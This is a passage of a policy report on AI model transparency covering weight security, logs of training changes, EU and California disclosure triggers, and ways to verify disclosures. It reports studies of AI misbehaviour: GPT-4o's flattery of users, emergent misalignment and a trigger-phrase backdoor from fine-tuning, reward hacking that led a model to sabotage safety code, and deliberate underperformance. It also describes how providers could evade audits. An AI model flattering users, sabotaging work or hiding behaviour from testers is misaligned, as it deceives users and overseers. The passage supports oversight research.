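The arguments from research, repeatability and independence are much stronger, and for most models they justify release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Tse and colleagues cite, accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. That risk depends on what people can already get elsewhere. If existing tools can do everything a new open model does just as cheaply, publishing it adds little risk. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend light checks for models well behind the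 best closed ones, standard evaluations for models that match them, and the most intensive testing, with an outside audit, for models that surpass them.

The gap in ability between open and closed models matters a great deal. Developers should measure it separately for each danger, because an open model can trail closed models overall but match them in one field. The UK AI Security Institute published such a comparison for cyberattacks in July 2026. A series of releases can also raise the total risk considerably, even if each release is only slightly riskier than the one before. The case for release is weakest for the first model to acquire a dangerous ability, because releasing it gives everyone that ability at once.

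### Evidence to share and an asset to guard

A policy that opens weights to scrutiny can conflict with one that protects them from theft. RAND explained in 2024 that weights attract thieves because someone who steals them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

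RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of RAND's work from a co-author's company, reports 38 attack methods.

| Level | Attackers that it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
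| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

At level 2, a developer keeps the weights only on servers and concentrates the copies in a few controlled systems. At level 3, even authorised staff use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, for example, a thief would need about eight months to remove a 2.1-terabyte file, while ordinary text answers would still get through.

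These measures reduce the conflict, because software that lets an employee use the weights without copying them can let an outside examiner do the same. A developer that reaches level 3 has therefore already built much of what remote inspection requires. A regulator that demands its own copy works against these measures by creating another place to guard and another group of insiders.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, made a personal guess that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3. Companies do not publish their levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections against theft and misuse that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic defines its levels differently from RAND. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's rewritten safety policy commits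 it to at least these protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do. The policy recommends stricter protections for the industry as a whole, including RAND's level 4, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also has a section on external reviewers and their access.

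Lawmakers mostly avoid the conflict by protecting only weights that the developer has not published. The text of SB 53 sets this limit, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) finds the same one in the EU's code of practice, which also covers threats from insiders. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* explains that the Illinois law requires safeguards against theft and tampering. A drafter who adds a right of inspection to such a law should state that approved examiners count as authorised users. Otherwise a developer could cite its security duties to refuse them access.

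Records of how a developer trained a model also need protection, and they are harder to protect than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to training methods and design know-how. A company can lock away the very large file that holds the weights, but a person may be able to pass on a good training method in a conversation. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. A disclosure law should therefore not automatically give the training records to an examiner who needs only the weights.

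### Choosing access for one named danger

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a frontier model can break into a company's network without human help. The developer plans to offer the model as an online service in two months and will keep the weights private.

The regulator needs to find out the most the model can do for a determined user. Its testers can start by querying a version without refusals or filters, giving it a simulated network and the tools an attacker would have. If the model breaks into the network, the regulator needs no deeper access to answer this question.

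If the model fails, the testers cannot yet tell whether it lacks the ability or they prompted it badly, so they should ask for grey-box access on the developer's servers. Token probabilities show whether the model came close to choosing the right steps, and fine-tuning it on similar tasks shows whether a little training is enough to make it succeed. The testers also need the developer's own test methods and results, to find out whether its staff got further. This is roughly the middle of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, and they consider it suitable for a model with a significant jump in ability.

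The testers also need enough time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is long enough to run existing tests but rarely long enough to design new ones or fix them. Under the EU's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and the developer's schedule allows for that. The developer should keep the tested version available afterwards, because a model can change a lot in the last weeks before release.

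Grey-box access is enough to assess this danger, because testers can find out what the model can do by having it attempt relevant tasks under favourable conditions. With a copy of the weights, they would run much the same tests, but the regulator would first have to buy the hardware and protect the file from foreign intelligence services. Public release would give attackers the model whose danger the regulator was trying to judge.

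The testers would need more access if the case changed in either of two ways. If they suspected that the model was deliberately performing badly, they would need white-box access, either remotely or in a secure facility, to look for signs of this in its internal activity. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the testers would have to examine what the model could do after extensive tampering, because no filter or later correction would protect the public. Tse and colleagues say that such an audit requires full access to the weights and internal states. The developer could still provide this access on its own premises before publishing the weights.

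## Recording changes to a model's training

Readers need a modification record, which is a log of changes to a model's weights, to judge whether earlier test results still hold. Deciding what each entry should contain is fairly easy, but it is much harder to decide how large a change must be before the developer has to report it, since even a small change can have large effects.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

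The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 is a well-documented example. By OpenAI's account, the company combined several changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

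Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and checked for serious safety problems. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The automated results looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, who try each model by hand, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had no score to support that impression because none of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

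OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. Afterwards it promised to tell users about changes to ChatGPT's models, however subtle, and to list the known limitations of each one. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let bad behaviour block a launch even when a model's test scores are good. Outsiders would then learn when a model changed and what limitations OpenAI knew of, but the promises do not commit OpenAI to publishing the data, reward signals or test scores behind each update.

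### What an entry should contain

An entry should let someone who took no part in the work find out which model changed, how, why and with what result. The table lists seven items to record, using OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update as an example.

| Item | What to record | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | The exact earlier version, with a hash of its weights | The GPT-4o version then in ChatGPT, with no hash |
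| Date | When training ended and when users got the result | Users got it on 24 and 25 April 2025 |
| Kind of training | Fine-tuning, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning, merging or rounding | Post-training with several reward signals |
| Data | Sources, amount, and any model that generated it | Newer data and users' ratings, amounts unknown |
| Aim | The behaviour that the developer rewarded | Better use of feedback, memory and newer data |
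| Tests before and after | The same tests on both versions, and known gaps | Good automated and A/B results, no test for flattery |
| Approval | Who approved the release, and any objections | Some testers had doubts, and OpenAI did not name who decided |

A product name is not enough to identify the parent model, as the GPT-4o case showed. A hash of the weights file ties the entry to that one file, and the developer can give the hash to an auditor without revealing the weights.

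The entry on data should name any model that wrote the training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same starting model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models were built from different starting models. An auditor reading the numbers would have found nothing about owls, so the only useful clue in a record would be the name of the model that produced them.

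The developer should describe the aim of a change in more detail than "improved helpfulness". For reinforcement learning, the developer should list the reward signals and say which of them are new. The relative weight of each signal is probably a trade secret, but an auditor could see it. In the GPT-4o case, a reader who knew only that OpenAI had added newer data would have had no reason to look for flattery.

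Scores are useful only if the developer runs the same tests in the same way on the parent and the new version. The developer should also list the behaviours it did not test. A note that no launch test covered flattery would have been a good reason to take the testers' doubts more seriously.

A job title is usually enough to identify who approved a change, but the entry should make clear what that person was responsible for. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment in the EU's code that has providers assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An entry could record that the risk's owner approved the change and that someone from assurance checked the tests. An auditor would want to know if one person did both.

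### How a small dataset can change a model

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short coding exchanges in which the user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and statements that it wanted to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a wider set of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

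Besides the security-course version, the researchers also fine-tuned models on secure code, and those models did not become misaligned. Misalignment from insecure code was much weaker when they used only 500 distinct examples, repeated to match the original number of training steps. An entry therefore has to record what the data taught the model to do, in what context, and how many distinct examples there were.

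In a further experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. A before-and-after test that left out the phrase would have shown no change.

Later researchers found the effect in other models and with other data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. For an open 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on the insecure code, they measured a rate of only 6%, and many of its answers were incoherent. They also produced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*,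 Miles Wang of OpenAI and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse it. A model can therefore go wrong and recover within two modifications that whoever keeps the record might dismiss as minor.

These researchers chose bad data on purpose, and a careful company would usually notice 6,000 insecure programs. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied a case closer to an accident. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and it also misbehaved elsewhere. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that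 cheating was acceptable in these tasks largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. A list of datasets would not include that instruction, so the record should also describe the tasks, rewards and prompts used in training.

Most fine-tuning does not have such effects, and the first experiment used eight questions on which misalignment showed up clearly. But the size of a modification is a poor guide to how much it will change a model's behaviour.

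### What the laws count as a change

SB 53, AB 2013 and the EU's guidelines each use a different test for a new disclosure.

| Rule | Trigger | Who applies it first | What the company then owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deploying a "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer | A new transparency report |
| AB 2013 | Releasing an update that materially changes functionality or performance | The developer | A new summary of training data |
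| EU guidelines, original provider | Any further development of the model | The developer | Up-to-date documentation |
| EU guidelines, another company | Using more than a third of the original training compute | The modifier | Documentation of its own changes and data |

The enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not define "substantially modified", so each large developer in effect decides in its safety framework which changes count. That decision is still enforceable. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications but do not have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never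 learn which changes they count as substantial.

Anthropic has argued for much the same trigger, with developers publishing system cards at deployment and updating them after a substantial modification. A flexible term like this can cover kinds of training that nobody has invented yet, but the developer has to judge whether a change is substantial before releasing it. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle, so a company in its position would probably have decided in good faith that no report was due.

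AB 2013 applies to a broader set of changes. Mondaq describes it as covering any new version, release or update that materially changes how a system functions or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning. Unlike AB 2013, SB 53 probably does not cover a small company that fine-tunes an open model, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The GPT-4o update very likely changed performance materially, but AB 2013 would have required only a revised summary of the training data. That summary might have mentioned users' ratings without explaining that OpenAI had begun using them as a reward signal.

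The EU treats changes by a model's original provider differently from changes by other companies. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run, and anything the provider later does to it counts as part of the same model. The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout, with no minimum size for a change. This is the strictest of the triggers for the original developer, although officials see the documentation only if they ask for it.

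For other companies, the EU uses the one-third test. The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider. That rule depends on both the system's purpose and its training.

### Working out the one-third test

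Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model. Another company that modified the model would become a provider only if its changes took more than 1 × 10²⁵ operations.

A company that fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens can estimate its compute with the usual formula:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸

The threshold is about 2.4 million times higher. To reach it with the same model, the company would have to train on about 24 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as the Allen Institute used to train its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 before post-training.

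When a company trains all of a model's parameters in the ordinary way, the parameter count cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the number of tokens. A company modifying that Olmo model would need about 1.9 trillion tokens. If each of the 6,000 insecure-code exchanges had 300 tokens, the whole set had 1.8 million, roughly a millionth as many.

A modifier often cannot find out how much compute the original developer used. Wan and colleagues found that training compute and training data are among the subjects companies are most secretive about. If the modifier cannot estimate the figure either, it must use a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other model. The second fallback can be much stricter than the actual threshold. If a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train,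 the actual threshold is a third of that, 3 × 10²⁴, which is about 90 times the fallback. A customer that modifies a model can therefore become a provider because the developer did not disclose its compute. Even so, the fine-tuning run above uses nearly 8,000 times less compute than the lower fallback.

The guidelines also accept compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so if the reported figure is 3 × 10²⁵, the one-third threshold could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵. Their section on modifiers leaves it unclear whether two fine-tuning runs count as one modification. If a company fine-tunes a model twice, each time with a fifth of the original compute, it crosses the threshold only if the runs are counted together.

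The Commission gives sensible reasons for the test. A company can apply it without specialist staff, and a relative threshold treats small and large models alike, because training on each additional token takes more compute in a larger model. The Commission expects a modification this large to change a model significantly, and says the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effect on systemic risk. This implies that original providers can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The emergent misalignment experiments are strong evidence against that assumption, because their results surprised even the researchers who ran them.

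The guidelines leave some room for a broader reading because they call the one-third figure an "indicative criterion" for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An official could argue that a company that removes the safeguards from a powerful model using little compute has changed its systemic risk. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later FAQ in which duties depend on the level of modification and on who operates the result. But the European Commission's general FAQ presents the compute test as decisive, and a company that relied on it would have a good defence.

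The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission issued them on 18 July 2025 and can revise them at any time. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026. This may be an error, but a company close to the guidelines' threshold should check for a newer version.

### Choosing a better trigger

The main alternatives to a compute threshold are a change in test results, any change in the weights, and a fixed schedule.

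| Trigger | What it misses | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| A large share of the original compute | Nearly all fine-tuning, including small changes with large effects | Very little |
| A change in test results | Behaviour that nobody tests | Tests for every version, reports for some |
| Any change to weights in use | New system prompts, tools and filters | An entry for every update |
| Fixed dates | Changes that the developer makes and reverses between reports | Predictable |

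A trigger based on test results comes closest to what readers care about, and it ignores harmless changes. But it would have failed for GPT-4o, whose automated scores looked good. Chance variation in scores can also set it off. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. If the developer runs the test twice on the same weights, the two scores will differ by five percentage points or more about a third of the time. With 2,000 questions, this happens less than once in 500 comparisons. A rule that requires a report after any five-point change therefore has to set a minimum number of questions. It should also fix the list of tests in advance, so that developers can't drop tests on which the new version did worse.

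Requiring a record whenever a model's weights change leaves the least to judgement. The drafter has to limit the requirement to versions that someone uses, since weights change at every step of training. It should also cover adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a company can train without changing the original file. Turner and colleagues used a single very small adapter to make a 14-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned, and a rule covering only changes to the original file would not have required a record of it.

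The amount of paperwork depends on which companies have to comply. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year before the withdrawal, which would have meant five entries. But if 10,000 companies that adapt other companies' models each retrained once a month, they would produce 120,000 entries a year, which no regulator would read. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that such companies can add dangerous abilities or weaken safeguards, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective. They also note, in an abstract on GovAI's website, that these companies are numerous and diverse. Both observations are right, and together they favour requiring a wide range of companies to keep records but only rarely to file them.

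Much of the record-keeping can be automatic. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, the service already has the parent version, the date, the training file and the resulting weights. It could save those details automatically, and the customer would add only the aim and the test results. The European Commission suggests that control over the weights may help decide who counts as the modifier in such cases, so it would make sense for the developer to keep the automatic part of the record.

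Periodic reports are easy to plan and enforce, because a missing report is obvious, but they are too slow on their own. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in general use for only a few days, so a quarterly report describing the current model at the end of June would have omitted it.

The best arrangement probably combines a log with published reports. The developer would log every change to weights in use, keep the log on file for auditors, and send downstream providers a short notice of each change. It would publish a new report if a score on the fixed tests moved by more than a set amount, or if the developer introduced a new reward signal or a new kind of training data. The second condition would have required a report on the GPT-4o update before anyone knew that it flattered users. Every quarter, the developer would confirm to the regulator that the log was complete. A company that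 fine-tunes someone else's model for a small number of users would only have to keep the log.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers also train models for their own staff, sometimes long before the public gets them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on models that do privileged work, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. It includes models that outsiders can also use, because the work creates the risk. A misaligned model could put vulnerabilities into code or corrupt the data for its successor. A modification unknown outside the company could therefore affect a product that millions of people use.

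The disclosure triggers above mostly do not cover models used only inside a company. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to third parties. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the law does not list what they must contain. AB 2013 exempts systems that only a company and its affiliates use.

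The EU covers more. Under the guidelines, a company that uses a model internally places it on the market if it uses the model for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A model that screens a bank's loan applications would qualify, but it is unclear whether one that helps engineers write training code would count as essential. The guidelines define a model's life broadly, which suggests that if the internal model is a further-trained version of one already on the market, the existing documentation should cover it. The EU's code also requires providers of the riskiest models to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify the details.

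They propose a list of disclosures. On training, the main one is how the internal model relates to the company's public ones, for example whether it is a fine-tuned or distilled version (a distilled model is one that learned from another model's outputs). Others concern use and control:

- the tasks that the model does, and how long it works without human direction
- the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews
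- the safeguards, and how the company has tried to defeat them
- roughly how many employees have access

The company would also report scores on a few public tests of research and coding ability after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

Companies have reasons to resist these disclosures. A competitor could learn of a new pretraining run months before release, or respond to news of heavy internal use by automating its own research faster. The tests take a lot of computing and may soon be too easy for the best models. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can tell regulators and auditors first and the public later, and can publish summaries instead of exact figures. Some companies already volunteer some of this information. Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development. OpenAI has said that its researchers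 used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases.

The 90-day limit prevents a company from avoiding reports by calling every update minor. It still leaves gaps, because a company that gave its engineers a new version every week would produce about 13 versions between reports. A log of every internal version would fill most of these gaps with little extra work, since the company needs the same information to run its own experiments. The log should start on the day staff first use a version for privileged work, and it should list the later models that the version helped to train or test. If the company then finds that an internal model had been misbehaving, it can use the log to identify which products to examine again.

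## Checking that a disclosure is true

A false disclosure can look the same as an honest one, so an inspector has to check that a given file is the disclosed model, that the public service runs that model, that the parameter count is right, and that the weights came from the training described. The first check takes less than an hour of computing, but nobody can yet do the last one fully for a large model.

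### Matching a file to its filing

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. An inspector with access to a model's weights can therefore hash the file and compare the result with the code in the developer's filing. Hashing a file the size of Mistral Large 4's takes about 35 minutes if the computer reads one gigabyte a second.

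Matching hashes show only that the two files are identical. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because saving the same weights in another format or rounding them to fewer digits also changes the hash. The filing should therefore give a hash for every version in use. It should also give hashes for the files that specify the architecture and how text is split into tokens, since the model can't run without them.

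The inspector also has to get the original hash from a reliable place. Zingg and colleagues describe an attacker who posts a tampered model on a copy of the developer's website. Someone who compares the download with the developer's real hash will notice the tampering, but many people don't check, and the fake site can show a hash that matches the tampered model. A public register of hashes would solve this. The EU's form accepts the address of an online service as evidence of a model's identity, but this is much weaker evidence than a hash because the company can change the weights behind the address at any time.

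Hashes can protect training records too. If a developer sends a regulator the hash of its modification log every month, the developer can't rewrite old entries without being caught. The regulator still has to trust that the entries were true when the developer wrote them.

### Testing what a service runs

Customers of an online service never receive the model's weight file, so they cannot hash it. The company running the service can save money by substituting a smaller model or a copy with more coarsely rounded weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

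Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name the model family they belonged to, but answered questions about their size or rounding correctly less than 5% of the time. A line in the system prompt often made a model claim to be a different one.

Statistical tests compare many answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy. When asked for a random number, language models give some numbers more often than others. Suppose an auditor asks the service and the trusted copy for a random number 50 times each, and the copy answers 7 on 30 occasions and the service on 12. If the two were the same model, a gap this large would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000.

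In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test from five simple questions of this kind. They ask the service each question 50 times and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers from the official service or, for two open models, from a copy they ran themselves. A dishonest reseller might recognise some of the questions and send those to the real model, so the test lets one strong mismatch outweigh four weak ones. The team tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting the stored answers cost at most 96 cents per model.

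Those results are for swaps between different models, and smaller changes are harder to catch. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) gave a service and a trusted copy of the model the same 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected about ten continuations of each snippet from both. Their test counts the positions at which two continuations match. If the service's continuations match the trusted copy's less often than continuations from the same source match each other, the models probably differ. At a 5% false alarm rate, the median detection rate for rounded and watermarked models was 77.4%. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

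The same test can reveal an undisclosed training modification. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples and detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the examples. Detection worked even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia text.

They then audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights, and some differed as much as a different model would. A software error can have the same effect, so this doesn't prove that those companies deceived anyone. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that no tested company saw the results before publication.

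Cai and colleagues got worse results with the same method. For smaller Llama models with weights rounded to 8 bits, the detection rate stayed below 20%. For larger ones, the test did no better than chance when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the rounded version. A detection rate measured on one model and one kind of change therefore may not hold for other models or changes.

A provider can also cheat by sending requests it recognises as part of an audit, such as well-known benchmark questions, to the genuine model and all others to a cheaper one. Auditors should therefore write new questions and send them from ordinary customer accounts.

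Honest providers can also fail these tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that one audit flagged a substituted model 78% of the time and a small change in the randomness setting 8% of the time. But it flagged the same model 61% of the time when the provider had changed how much reasoning the model did. Miao and colleagues likewise found that changed settings could make an unchanged model fail. A failed test is a good reason to ask the provider for an explanation, but a regulator should not fine a provider on that evidence alone.

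Token probabilities are stronger evidence than text, because even rounding a model's weights changes them. Cai and colleagues found that they also differ slightly between processors and software versions, so an auditor has to allow for this. The auditor also needs the provider to reveal the probabilities, and in March 2025 four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues listed did not. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related test, which takes each token the service chose and finds how highly a trusted copy of the model ranks it by probability. This test can work on a service that returns only text, but the auditor needs the trusted copy's probabilities.

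All of these tests need a trusted copy, and for a closed model only the developer has one. Customers can compare this month's answers with last month's to see whether something changed, but they can't tell whether either set came from the model in the filing. An inspector can get around this with two checks. On the developer's premises, the inspector hashes the file, runs it and records its answers to a secret set of questions. Later, the inspector puts the same questions to the public service without warning, using the same settings.

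Attested hardware offers a more direct check. A processor with a sealed area can sign a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, and users can compare that statement with the published hashes. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The sealed processor produced about 15% fewer tokens per second for a single user, but less than 3% fewer with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how companies run these services. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to use the system.

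### Estimating a model's size from outside

An inspector with the weights can count the parameters in minutes. Outsiders can only estimate the number, mostly from how many facts the model has memorised, because storing more takes more parameters.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested a way to estimate parameter counts, using 93 open-weight models whose sizes are public. The estimates were within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. For closed models, Li gives ranges that should contain the true size nine times out of ten. The range for GPT-5.4 is 334 billion to 3.4 trillion parameters, with a central estimate of 1.1 trillion.

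Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates only a minimum number of parameters for a model. For all 16 mixture-of-experts models he tested, the true size was above his minimum. But the minimums ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, and the results don't show where in that range a closed model falls. His minimum for GPT-5.4 is 111 billion parameters, which is consistent with Li's range but doesn't narrow it.

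Both methods can give wrong results if a model doesn't reproduce what it has learned. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has 236 billion parameters, far fewer than the roughly 1.3 trillion he estimates for the earlier Opus 4.6. He attributes the drop to the newer model's more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model. A developer could also train a model to forget famous texts. Neither method gives the active parameter count. Li found that a model's knowledge follows its total count more closely than its active count.

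These estimates could expose a filing that was wrong by a factor of ten. They cannot confirm a parameter count to the two significant figures that the EU's form requires, and often cannot confirm a size band. Li's range for GPT-5.4, for example, covers the form's top band and some of the sizes below it. Researchers have also recovered some exact technical details of closed models from extra information that services returned with their answers. Several large providers responded by restricting that information, so outside checks that rely on it may stop working at any time.

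### Tracing weights back to their training

When programmers publish a program's source code, others can often rebuild the program and check whether it matches the published version bit for bit. This doesn't work for a language model, because training twice on the same data with the same code almost never gives the same weights.

Repeating a training run can produce different weights, partly because developers deliberately randomize things such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer can record and repeat those choices, but rounding is harder to control. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Thousands of processors working in parallel don't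 always add their results in the same order, and each training step builds on the small differences left by the one before.

Retraining also takes too much computing for routine checks. The pretraining and midtraining of the larger Olmo 3 model took about a million processor-hours, and few outsiders have the hardware for that. Zingg and colleagues conclude that no outsider has a practical way to confirm that published weights came from the published data and code. Researchers have proposed four ways around this problem.

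In **proof-of-learning**, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, along with the data used between them. A verifier reruns a few stretches of training between checkpoints and checks that each ends close to the next saved copy. The inventors tested the idea on small image-recognition models. The verifier has to tolerate rounding differences, and a forger can use that tolerance to invent a plausible training history. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on.

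**Verifiable training** lets a verifier with different hardware reproduce the weights exactly, so the check doesn't have to tolerate small differences. The developer records how it rounded numbers wherever two machines might round differently, and the verifier follows the same choices. This has worked for models with about one billion parameters, but it is impractical for the largest models because the verifier has to repeat the computation.

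**A zero-knowledge proof** is a mathematical proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that certain weights came from a certain dataset without showing either. The proof is easy to check but takes an enormous amount of computation to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which proving a single prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters took 41 minutes. Training a language model takes vastly more computation than making one such prediction, and Zingg and colleagues judge that proofs of training require too much computation to be practical.

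**Attested training** uses the same sealed hardware that can check a service. The processor signs a record of the training code, and that code adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced. The developer cannot change the record afterwards without invalidating the signature. So far this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning. A verifier has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to attack the sealed area.

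Attested training is the most promising of the four methods for disclosure law because it already works for fine-tuning. Lawmakers could require it for model modifications long before anyone can use it for pretraining. The public can check the signed record only if the data, code and weights are all public, but a regulator could check a closed model's record confidentially.

Even a perfect proof would not show that the data were harmless. A few poisoned documents can give a model a hidden behaviour, and a dishonest developer can do similar damage by choosing the order of the data. Zingg and colleagues suggest that developers first publish a hash of the whole dataset, then use a public source of random numbers to select the parts to train on and their order. They add that researchers still need to find out how well this would work.

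### Finding an undisclosed parent model

A company may also leave out the model it started from. In March 2026, reports claimed that Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Investigating a claim like this is easier than verifying a whole training history, because anyone can run the suspected base model and compare it with the product.

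Engineers may accidentally leave the parent model's name in an identifier that the service returns with its answers. A model may also split text into tokens exactly as its parent does, which customers can sometimes see from the token counts on their bills. A matching tokenizer is weak evidence on its own, because developers can reuse another model's tokenizer without using its weights.

Shared mistakes are better evidence. If two unrelated models are asked when an obscure museum opened, and neither has learned the answer, they will probably give different years. If they repeatedly give the same wrong answers across hundreds of such questions, they probably have a common origin. Li uses the rate of identical wrong answers to distinguish models that share weights, models further trained from a common ancestor, and models trained from scratch. By this measure, each version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5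 looks newly trained rather than lightly revised from the one before.

A high rate of identical errors is a reason to ask for the training records, but it doesn't prove that two models share weights, because a model trained on another model's text might pick up some of its mistakes. A company that has to name its parent models, as the EU's form requires, would risk being caught if it left out an open one. A closed parent is harder to identify when outsiders cannot query it.

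### Inspectors, insiders and penalties

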